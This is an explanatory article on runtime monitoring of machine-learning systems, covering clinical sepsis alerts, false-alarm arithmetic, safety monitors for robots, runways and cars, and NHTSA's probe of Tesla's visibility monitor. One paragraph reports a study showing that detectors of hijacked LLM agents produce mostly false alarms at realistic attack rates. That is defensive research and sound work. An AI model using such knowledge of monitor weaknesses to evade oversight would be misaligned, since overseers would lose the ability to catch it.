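Both tests can be run only on predictions whose outcomes are known. If a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, each result arrives a month after the prediction. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also tracking how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as survival for five days. This shortens the wait, although a model could get worse at predicting late deaths while remaining good at predicting early ones. A hospital can also run a sequential test on something it knows immediately, such as the share of patients the model flags, but this would not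 have detected the change on the fever ward.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Some methods try to estimate the accuracy itself from unlabelled cases. One of them, *average thresholded confidence*, starts from a labelled test set on which, for example, a classifier got 885 of 1,000 scans right. Engineers find the confidence level that exactly 885 of the test scans exceed, say 72%. These needn't be the same 885 scans that the classifier got right. If 800 of the next 1,000 unlabelled scans exceed 72%, the estimated accuracy is 80%. This works if confidence falls with accuracy in the same way as before. It fails for inputs like the aeroplane that a cat-dog classifier labels "cat" with 99.3% confidence.

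Another method measures how often the networks in an ensemble agree. For a given input, let q_k be the share of networks that answer k. Two networks picked at random agree with probability

Σ_k q_k²

Suppose the ensemble is calibrated, so that q_k is also the probability that k is the right answer. Then a randomly picked network is also right with probability Σ_k q_k². Averaged over many cases, the agreement rate equals the accuracy, so accuracy can be estimated without labelling those cases. But when the networks share mistakes, the agreement rate is higher than the accuracy.

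The fever ward example proves that no such method can work for every kind of shift. The inputs and the model's outputs are identical before and after the change, so any method that uses only those must give the same estimate both times. The true accuracy falls from 92% to 68%, so that estimate must be at least 12 percentage points off at least once. More patients or a better formula wouldn't help, because unlabelled data contain no information about how inputs relate to right answers.

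Engineers can get an estimate if they are willing to assume what kind of shift has occurred. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. When 10% of patients have the disease, it flags 17% of everyone. One month it flags 24%. If this is a label shift, the new disease rate p satisfies

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.24

so p is 20%, and the model's accuracy has barely changed, from 89% to 88%. But if the extra flags come from a new virus with similar symptoms, the disease rate is still 10% and accuracy has dropped to 82%. The 24% figure fits both explanations equally well.

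### Tests on real changes

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried two-sample tests on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They compared several tests on artificially altered data and chose the maximum mean discrepancy. They applied it to the model's outputs, so the method didn't require knowing which patients had died.

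The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. With a moving 14-day window, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 and Ontario's first lockdown. Averaging over the long period had hidden this short, sharp change. But a moving window can also produce false alarms. The researchers moved theirs forward one day at a time for 18 months, which meant 550 tests. Even with the 1% limit that worked best for them, about five of those tests would give an alarm by chance if nothing had changed.

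They also found that it is hard to predict which changes will matter. Two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a blood test for heart damage, and the monitor detected no shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) had listed this switch among the technical changes that hospitals should watch for. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. This did produce shifts, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12.

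*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three drift detectors on chest X-rays from when COVID-19 emerged and on artificial changes. It concluded that tracking performance alone is a poor way to detect changes in the images. This is plausible because a model that detects enlarged hearts may keep finding them just as well while patients arrive with a disease it has no label for. How well the drift detectors worked depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics.

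So a drift detector can respond to a change that never shows up in performance figures, but that doesn't make it an earlier warning of the same problem. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, also about chest X-rays, separates three questions: whether a shift can be detected, whether it affects the model's task, and whether it does harm. A hospital needs to monitor the images to notice new kinds of patient, but it needs to compare some of the model's answers with radiologists' answers to know whether the model still finds enlarged hearts.

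### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, had several of these problems in succession. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). That version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk. It updated each patient's score several times an hour.

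Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on their own hospital's patients and found an AUROC of 0.63. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). The model sent an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). It also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

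Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified it from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

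A drift detector might not have found this problem, because there may have been no drift. By the Michigan definition, the model was probably weak from its first day at the hospital, and a test that compares this month with the first month can't detect a fault present in both.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports on a later study at the same hospital that showed how much the timing matters. The study covered 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis.

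| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect a serious infection. The model apparently relied on signs of that suspicion, such as tests and treatments already in the record, and did little better than chance before those appeared. A hospital that monitored only the top figure would have thought the model was working well, when its output mostly reflected what doctors already suspected.

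*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

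Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, describe the extra alerts as spurious. They say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. That is plausible, but the alert counts can't confirm it. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a sicker group of patients. But the cancellations alone can't explain the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 patients no longer there would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts would have been only 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker new patients, from drift or from both.

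The decision to pause seems right either way. Even accurate alerts can overwhelm an overstretched staff, and as Wong and colleagues note, many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis. But the decision depended on nurses noticing too many alerts. If the drift had made the model miss patients instead, nurses would have had no extra alerts to report.

Michigan had resumed using the first version for alerts by the time it moved to the second in late 2024. Epic had released the second version in 2022, with a different kind of model that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. In a 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. The second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only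 predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it seems to have largely fixed the problem that the 2024 study found.

Most alerts were still wrong. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed for this ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100 across health systems, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get a very different result. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

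Even the second version's measured accuracy depends on how one counts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied it in 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they used every score separately. The first figure measures whether the model picks out the right patients at some point, while the second is closer to what a nurse experiences when a particular alert appears. A hospital has to choose one method and keep to it, because switching could look like a sharp drop in the model's performance.

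### When an alert changes the outcome

Suppose that without any model, 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 80 cases. Forty flagged patients still deteriorate, along with the 20 the model missed.

| | Without treatment | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
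| Deteriorating patients the model had flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The model's predictions are as good as ever and have spared 40 people, but in the hospital's records it seems to have got much worse. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the recorded share of flagged patients who deteriorated differed from its true value by about 65% in relative terms, and the recorded share of cases caught differed by about 40%. A hospital that took such figures at face value might switch off a model because its predictions had helped prevent deterioration.

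The surest remedy is to hide the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. But once doctors rely on a model, that may put those patients at risk. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating what would have happened without the model instead. Let D be a recorded deterioration, A a flag, and CE the model's effect on the overall rate of deterioration. Then

true share of flagged patients who deteriorate = P(D given A) − CE / P(A)

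true share of cases caught = 1 − P(D and no flag) / (P(D) − CE)

In the example, the rate fell from 10% to 6%, so CE is −0.04. The formulas correctly give 0.20 + 0.04/0.20 = 40% and 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 80%.

The hospital never observes the 10%, so it has to estimate CE from how much the treatment helps the patients who get it and how many more patients get it than before. This requires an accurate account of everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and no test can show that the account is complete. The corrected figures closely tracked the true ones in simulation, but Ansari and colleagues have not yet extended the method to models that make repeated predictions for the same patient, so it can't yet be used for the sepsis model, which scores patients every 15 minutes.

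Sepsis alerts can also appear more accurate than they are. The standard criteria count an infection as suspected when a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help create the diagnosis it predicted. Wong and colleagues raise this concern about their own 2026 results. The switch to the second version probably changed little, since sepsis rates afterward were no different from historical ones and the hospitals had already been getting alerts from the first version. But a steady overall rate doesn't rule out a change in which patients receive the diagnosis, and the earlier alerts may already have influenced the historical rates.

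## How accurate must a detector be to be worth having?

Epic's second sepsis model ranks patients well, with an AUROC of up to 0.92, yet most of its alerts are wrong. This is partly because most patients don't have sepsis, so even a modest false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. The problem is much worse for a detector that checks whether a system has left its domain of use, if the system hardly ever does.

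### Rare events

Suppose a car is outside its domain for 1 minute in 10,000, and a monitor catches 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest. A million minutes of driving would produce these results.

| | Minutes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 100 | 95 |
| Inside the domain | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, fewer than 1 in 100. Someone who drives an hour a day would get about 219 false alarms a year and two real ones. Catching every dangerous minute instead of 95% of them would hardly change the proportion. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 normal minutes to about 1 in 10,500.

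In general, if π is the share of cases that are dangerous, the share of alarms that are real is

π · (share of dangerous cases caught) / [π · (share of dangerous cases caught) + (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate)].

AUROC doesn't depend on π, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still produce mostly false alarms. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken control of it. In the eleven earlier evaluations they examined, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, about 80% of its alerts would be real at the same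 threshold. The 7.6% figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% as the researchers varied how many of the harmless sessions were hard to tell from attacks.

A false-alarm rate means little without its unit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability of at least one alarm in a safe sequence. By that definition, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per minute has a 45% risk over an hour's drive, if false alarms are independent from minute to minute.

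Frequent false alarms can also make people slower or less likely to respond. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the false alarms to designers who set very sensitive thresholds to miss as little as possible. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of hospital monitors, 30 of 48 studies of alerting found mainly negative effects, and staff sometimes ignored alarms or switched them off. Results from driving studies are more mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

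### When an alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. If a share q of alarms is real, responding pays off on average when

q · (harm prevented by responding to a real alarm) > (1 − q) · (cost of responding to a false one).

For the car, the harm prevented by a necessary response has to be more than about 105 times the harm caused by an unnecessary one. Slowing down slightly might meet that requirement, but stopping on a motorway probably wouldn't, because an unnecessary stop there is dangerous.

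Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out the break-even point for simulated robot arms. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot abandons its attempt, resets and starts again. They measured costs in resets and assumed that the time for a typical successful attempt costs a tenth of a reset. In simplified notation, the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor breaks even is

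f* = [p / (1 − p)] · d · s / k

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures the monitor catches, s the average saving from stopping a failing attempt early, and k the cost of an unnecessary reset. In one setting, 13.7% of attempts failed and a simple monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, caught 88% of them. Stopping a failing attempt saved 0.09 resets, while an unnecessary reset cost 1.24, so one false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 real ones. The break-even rate was 1.01%, and the monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%.

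Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have been worth having only if it raised false alarms on at most 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts. In the two main settings, none of the monitors tested clearly beat leaving the robot alone. On weaker robot policies, which failed more often, one monitor reduced costs in three of six tests.

These results depend on the failures being minor. Every failure in the experiment was a robot running out of time, so stopping it saved only the remaining time. If a failure could injure someone, s would be much larger, and the monitor could raise many more false alarms and still be worth having.

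### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that compare a system with and without its monitor. Let S be a score for how safe the events following a prediction are, and M a score for how much of its task the system completes. Averaged over the conditions of use,

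safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(with a perfect model) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor).

The first two measures add up to the hazard of the model without the detector. If every wrong answer is equally dangerous and rejecting an answer is always safe, the three measures become the shares of all cases in which the detector catches an error, misses an error, and rejects a right answer.

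Those assumptions can make a monitor look much better than it is. In one test, researchers simulated a car driving down a city street as a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and added faults such as smoke and sun flare to the camera images. The monitor made the car brake if the contrast was too low or the detected objects changed implausibly between frames. When scored on single images, it caught about three quarters of the errors and rejected right answers on only 6.5% of images. Without the monitor, the car had accidents in 15% of runs. The monitor prevented half of these but cut availability by 80%. That drop is partly an artefact, because the car never set off again after an emergency stop.

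Rejecting a correct answer can also be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for drones that have to make an emergency landing. If the monitor rejects every landing zone the model proposes, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged on whether it rejected unsafe zones, but about a third when judged on where the drone would come down, because it sometimes rejected the only good zone.

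### The runway monitors

Dario and colleagues used the simplified measures in their runway experiment. The model, a small object detector called YOLOv5-n, was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images, which showed 79 runways that were not in its training data. They added three monitors:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's recorded position and attitude against the approach cone.
- The OOD monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
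- The model-scope monitor is the kind that draws boxes around the model's internal values, here fitted only to its correct training detections.

The first three columns of figures below are the paper's results, as percentages of all test images. The last two are calculations from those results and do not appear in the paper. They give the errors that rejecting the same number of images at random would catch, and the error rate among the images the monitors accept.

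| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Caught by random rejection | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 | 19.9 |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 18.1 |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 5.6 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 | 17.7 |

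The system was wrong on 20.2% of images. Together, the monitors rejected 40.8% of all images, made up of 9.7% on which the system was wrong and 31.1% on which it was right. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on about 8.2% of images. A pilot who used only the accepted answers would get wrong answers 17.7% of the time instead of 20.2%.

Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors are complementary because the gain from combining them nearly matches the sum of their separate gains. The separate gains add up to 12.7 points, and the combination gained 9.7, or 76% of the sum. But three monitors that rejected images independently at random, at the same rates as these, would gain 85% of the sum without detecting anything. The OOD monitor also added little on these images. Adding it to the other two meant rejecting another 13% of images, and the model was wrong about as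 often on those as on the images that remained.

The case that the monitors complement each other is stronger on the artificially damaged images, where the approach-cone check does not help. The table shows some results for the other two monitors, again as percentages of all images.

| Damage | Model wrong | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: right answers rejected | Model-scope monitor: errors caught | Model-scope monitor: right answers rejected |
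|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Strong brightness | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Medium fog | 26.1 | 19.9 | 58.7 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

The OOD monitor caught every error under heavy noise and strong brightness by rejecting every image. Rejecting everything is sensible when a camera is broken, but it isn't evidence that the monitor can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Under light noise it rejected nearly everything, although the model was still right on 68% of images. Under medium frosted blur it missed most of the errors and did slightly worse than rejecting images at random.

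The model-scope monitor did badly under heavy noise, where it rejected almost half of the right answers but only 6% of the wrong ones. One likely reason is that it checks the model's detections, so it may have nothing to check when the model finds no runway.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because such damage is rare. This seems reasonable for camera faults, and also for fog, which their ODD excludes but their ODD monitor can't detect. So the experiment shows that one kind of monitor can detect problems that another misses, but not that running all three is worthwhile on ordinary images. The team chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so more sophisticated ones may perform better. They also say that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

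### Setting a threshold for an unknown threat

Engineers usually set a monitor's threshold by trying every possible threshold on labelled examples and keeping the one that does best on some measure. The examples should include the kind of danger the monitor will meet, but the engineers may not know what that will be.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* tested how much the choice of examples for setting a monitor's threshold matters. It covered 24 combinations of image collection, network and monitor, each tested against nine threats, including unfamiliar objects, blurred images and deliberate tampering. The researchers set each threshold using one of four sets of examples: ordinary images alone, or ordinary images plus the threat being tested, the eight other threats, or all nine.

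Thresholds worked best when they were set using ordinary images and examples of the threat the model would later face. But engineers who had such examples would normally use them to train the model. Adding the other eight threats made these thresholds worse, probably because the threats varied so much that the scores for right and wrong answers spread out and overlapped. When the future threat was unknown, using ordinary images alone worked at least as well overall as adding other threats.

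The measure used to choose the threshold matters too. With F1, the procedure chose a threshold that rejected every input in 116 of 864 experiments. As with the robot detectors, flagging everything can earn a high F1 when errors are common. The researchers had better results with

g-mean = √[(share of errors caught) · (share of right answers accepted)]

which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. But g-mean gives the two shares equal weight, whatever the costs. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues instead chose thresholds that minimised cost, five of their eight combinations of monitor and response ended up with thresholds that never raised an alarm in the test.

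A threshold may also stop working as intended after deployment. In the same robot experiments, one learned monitor was set for a 5% false-alarm rate but produced 26.5%. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a fixed threshold produced false-alarm rates from 8% to 23% across different sets of simulated tasks. Adjusting the threshold after successful runs held the rate at 8–9%, but it rose to 19–37% when several changes occurred together. Adjusting it after failed runs as well nearly eliminated false alarms in one set of tasks, but reduced the share of failures flagged from 94% to 29%.

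### Detection in a safety argument

A detector can still help to justify using a system if engineers can show how often it works. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give the example of a system that recognises stop signs in Germany. The safety target is that it misses no more than 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning. They use the bound

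P(missed sign without warning) ≤ m(1 − o − d) + o(1 − e)

where m is the model's miss rate inside its domain, o the share of cases outside the domain, d the share of the model's own misses that a runtime check detects, and e the share of out-of-domain cases detected. Since nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the domain, they assume that the model fails on all of it.

They suppose that 0.05% of cases are outside the domain, and that half of these occur because the car has left Germany. If satellite positioning detects 99% of that half, the share of out-of-domain cases detected is e = 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5%. They count the other half, such as newly designed signs, as undetected. Each addition to the argument changes how good the model has to be.

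| What the argument takes into account | Highest miss rate allowed in testing |
|---|---|
| The system never leaves its domain | 0.20% |
| It leaves the domain in 0.05% of cases | 0.15% |
| A runtime check also detects 30% of the model's own misses | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning also detects 49.5% of out-of-domain cases | 0.25% |

If 0.1% of the test labels might be wrong, the last figure falls back to 0.15%. The formula also implies that, with this level of detection, even a perfect model would miss the target if the car were outside its domain in more than about 0.4% of cases.

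Kläs and colleagues also recommend using learned detectors for unfamiliar inputs, but doubt that a calculation like this should include any benefit from them. Engineers can measure such a detector's false alarms on ordinary data, but they have no representative sample of out-of-domain inputs for measuring its misses. This doubt seems right, but it means the 49.5% comes entirely from the part of the problem that a simple location check can solve.

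### Proving a low miss rate

Suppose engineers test a monitor on n independent dangerous cases and it catches every one. If its true miss rate were 1%, the probability of this would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Engineers therefore need about 300 cases without a miss to claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000. If the monitor misses one case, they need about 473 cases in total to claim a rate below 1%.

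The car that is outside its domain for 1 minute in 10,000 would have to be driven for about 50,000 hours to collect 300 such minutes. False alarms are much easier to study because normal minutes are plentiful. Engineers can stage dangerous cases instead of waiting for them, but then they have to decide which ones to stage.

The cases also have to be independent, so 300 pictures of one fog bank don't count as 300 cases. If all the images of a runway tended to succeed or fail together, catching every error on the 79 test runways would only support a claim that the miss rate is below about 3.7%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had this problem because their robot tests were variations on ten basic tasks. When they allowed for this, the upper end of the 95% range for one monitor's added burden doubled, from 0.14 to 0.28 resets per completed task.

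Even if the test cases are independent, the claim covers only the kinds of case tested, in about the proportions tested. Three hundred successes in fog support a claim about fog, but they are no evidence that the monitor would detect a redesigned stop sign.

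## What should happen after an alarm, and is there time for it?

A monitor would be no use if it flagged the redesigned stop sign as unfamiliar only after the car had passed it. In most cars on sale, the driver has to respond to an alarm. The driver must notice it, look at the road, work out what is wrong and act while the car keeps moving. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), the car travels 300 metres during a ten-second handover.

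### Dividing up the time

If the danger is a stationary object at distance D, the car stops in time only if

v · (t_detect + t_alert + t_driver) + v² / (2b) ≤ D

where v is the car's speed and b is its deceleration when braking. The three times are how long the monitor takes to recognise the problem, how long the system then takes to warn the driver, and how long the driver takes to start braking.

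Suppose a car enters fog at 30 metres a second, with a stopped lorry hidden 200 metres ahead. The detection and alert times below are made up, but the driver's response time is close to the average in experiments.

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor recognises that the cameras can't see well enough | 2.0 s | 60 m |
| The system warns the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| The driver looks up, understands and starts to brake | 2.7 s | 81 m |
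| The car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² | 5.0 s | 75 m |
| Total | 10.2 s | 231 m |

The car needs 231 metres to stop and has only 200, so it hits the lorry at about 69 km/h. If the monitor had detected the fog one second sooner, the car would have hit it at about 12 km/h.

Some rules set a minimum time for the handover. United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane without constant supervision. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, except after a severe failure. This works only if the system can keep driving safely for those ten seconds. That is a reasonable assumption when the car is approaching the end of the road it was approved for, because it can issue the request early, but not when fog has suddenly blocked the cameras' view.

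### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators. Drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the alert included a sound or a vibration. They were slower if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road.

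Many such experiments put drivers a few seconds away from a simulated collision, so the short averages partly reflect how little time they had. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The fastest took about 2 seconds and the slowest nearly 26 seconds. These times seem a better guide to how long people need before they feel ready. Researchers also usually stop timing when the driver first steers, brakes or switches the system off, which a driver can do without understanding the problem.

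Many drivers will need longer than the average time, so a designer can't safely allow only the average. People in an experiment also know that something is likely to happen, whereas a driver on an ordinary commute may have had no alert for months.

Psychologists have long known that people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump, which it did 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more after that. Driving is more varied than watching a dial, so these percentages don't apply to drivers. But the signals on the road are also much rarer. If a car left its domain for one minute in 10,000, its driver would have to catch this about once every 167 hours, compared with once every two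 and a half minutes on average for Mackworth's volunteers.

Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) explains that people watch a system less carefully when it handles routine work smoothly, which researchers call *automation complacency*. This makes the effect of improving the system hard to predict. A new version that fails half as often will lead to more crashes if its drivers are three times as likely to miss a failure, but fewer if they are only slightly more likely to miss one.

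### The investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route under the driver's supervision. It relies on cameras alone to monitor the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it also developed a runtime monitor, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls a degradation detection system. The monitor is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

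NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust that led the agency to open an investigation in October 2024. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. The agency first described the possible defect broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed this to a suspected failure of the monitor to detect the problem and warn the driver properly. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), this is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

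NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine crashes, one fatal and another with an injury. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In the crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

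Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis indicated that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but not that it would have prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

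Nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails, because NHTSA picked these cases for having ended in a crash and has published no count of the times the monitor warned a driver soon enough. The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency was also looking at six more recent incidents. So there is fairly good evidence that the monitor can miss ordinary glare and dust, but none on whether it does so one time in ten or one in ten thousand.

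In July 2026 the agency asked for some of the missing figures. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 requests, and one of them breaks the response down much as the fog example does. For each kind of reduced visibility that makes FSD hand over control, and each level of severity, Tesla has to give the time

- from when the obscured view first appears until the system recognises it,
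- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged,
- from the first detection until any alert to the driver,
- from the alert until the system disengages.

Tesla must also describe any braking or steering the car does as the system disengages, and supply its research on how fast drivers react. NHTSA could use this information to work out whether a driver at a given speed has enough road left to react.

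The same request asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. In those conditions the system gives no alert, so it makes no difference how fast the driver could respond to one. Tesla can list only the conditions it has found through testing or crashes, but even a partial list would tell drivers where they have to watch for danger themselves.

NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether the company tested how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to step in. A silent message helps only a driver who looks at the screen, and the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected suggest that drivers respond faster to a sound. Tesla may still have had a good reason for the change, such as too many false alarms. NHTSA separately asks what the company did to reduce false alarms and whether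 this led to more misses.

The agency also wants everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras. Radar has weaknesses, but fog and glare affect it much less than they affect a camera. A monitor with both sensors could detect when the radar picked up a vehicle that the cameras did not, while a monitor with only cameras has to estimate how poor the image is from the image itself. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a companion document that closed the first phase of the case, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" had eliminated the problem with glare. In its July letter, the agency asks for the tests of that technique.

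Tesla says the driver must supervise the car at all times. KSL's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts* reports that the company told NHTSA its owner's manual says the vehicle is not autonomous and drivers must remain vigilant. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, noted in a message to the company that the manuals also tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. If drivers do all this, a late alert matters less, because someone who is watching the road can see fog without being told. The argument is weaker for glare, which can blind a camera at an angle that hardly bothers the driver. A driver also can't tell by looking at the road that the software has lost track of the car in front.

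Tesla has also encouraged drivers to expect more than the manual promises. The July letter lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, answered a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions".

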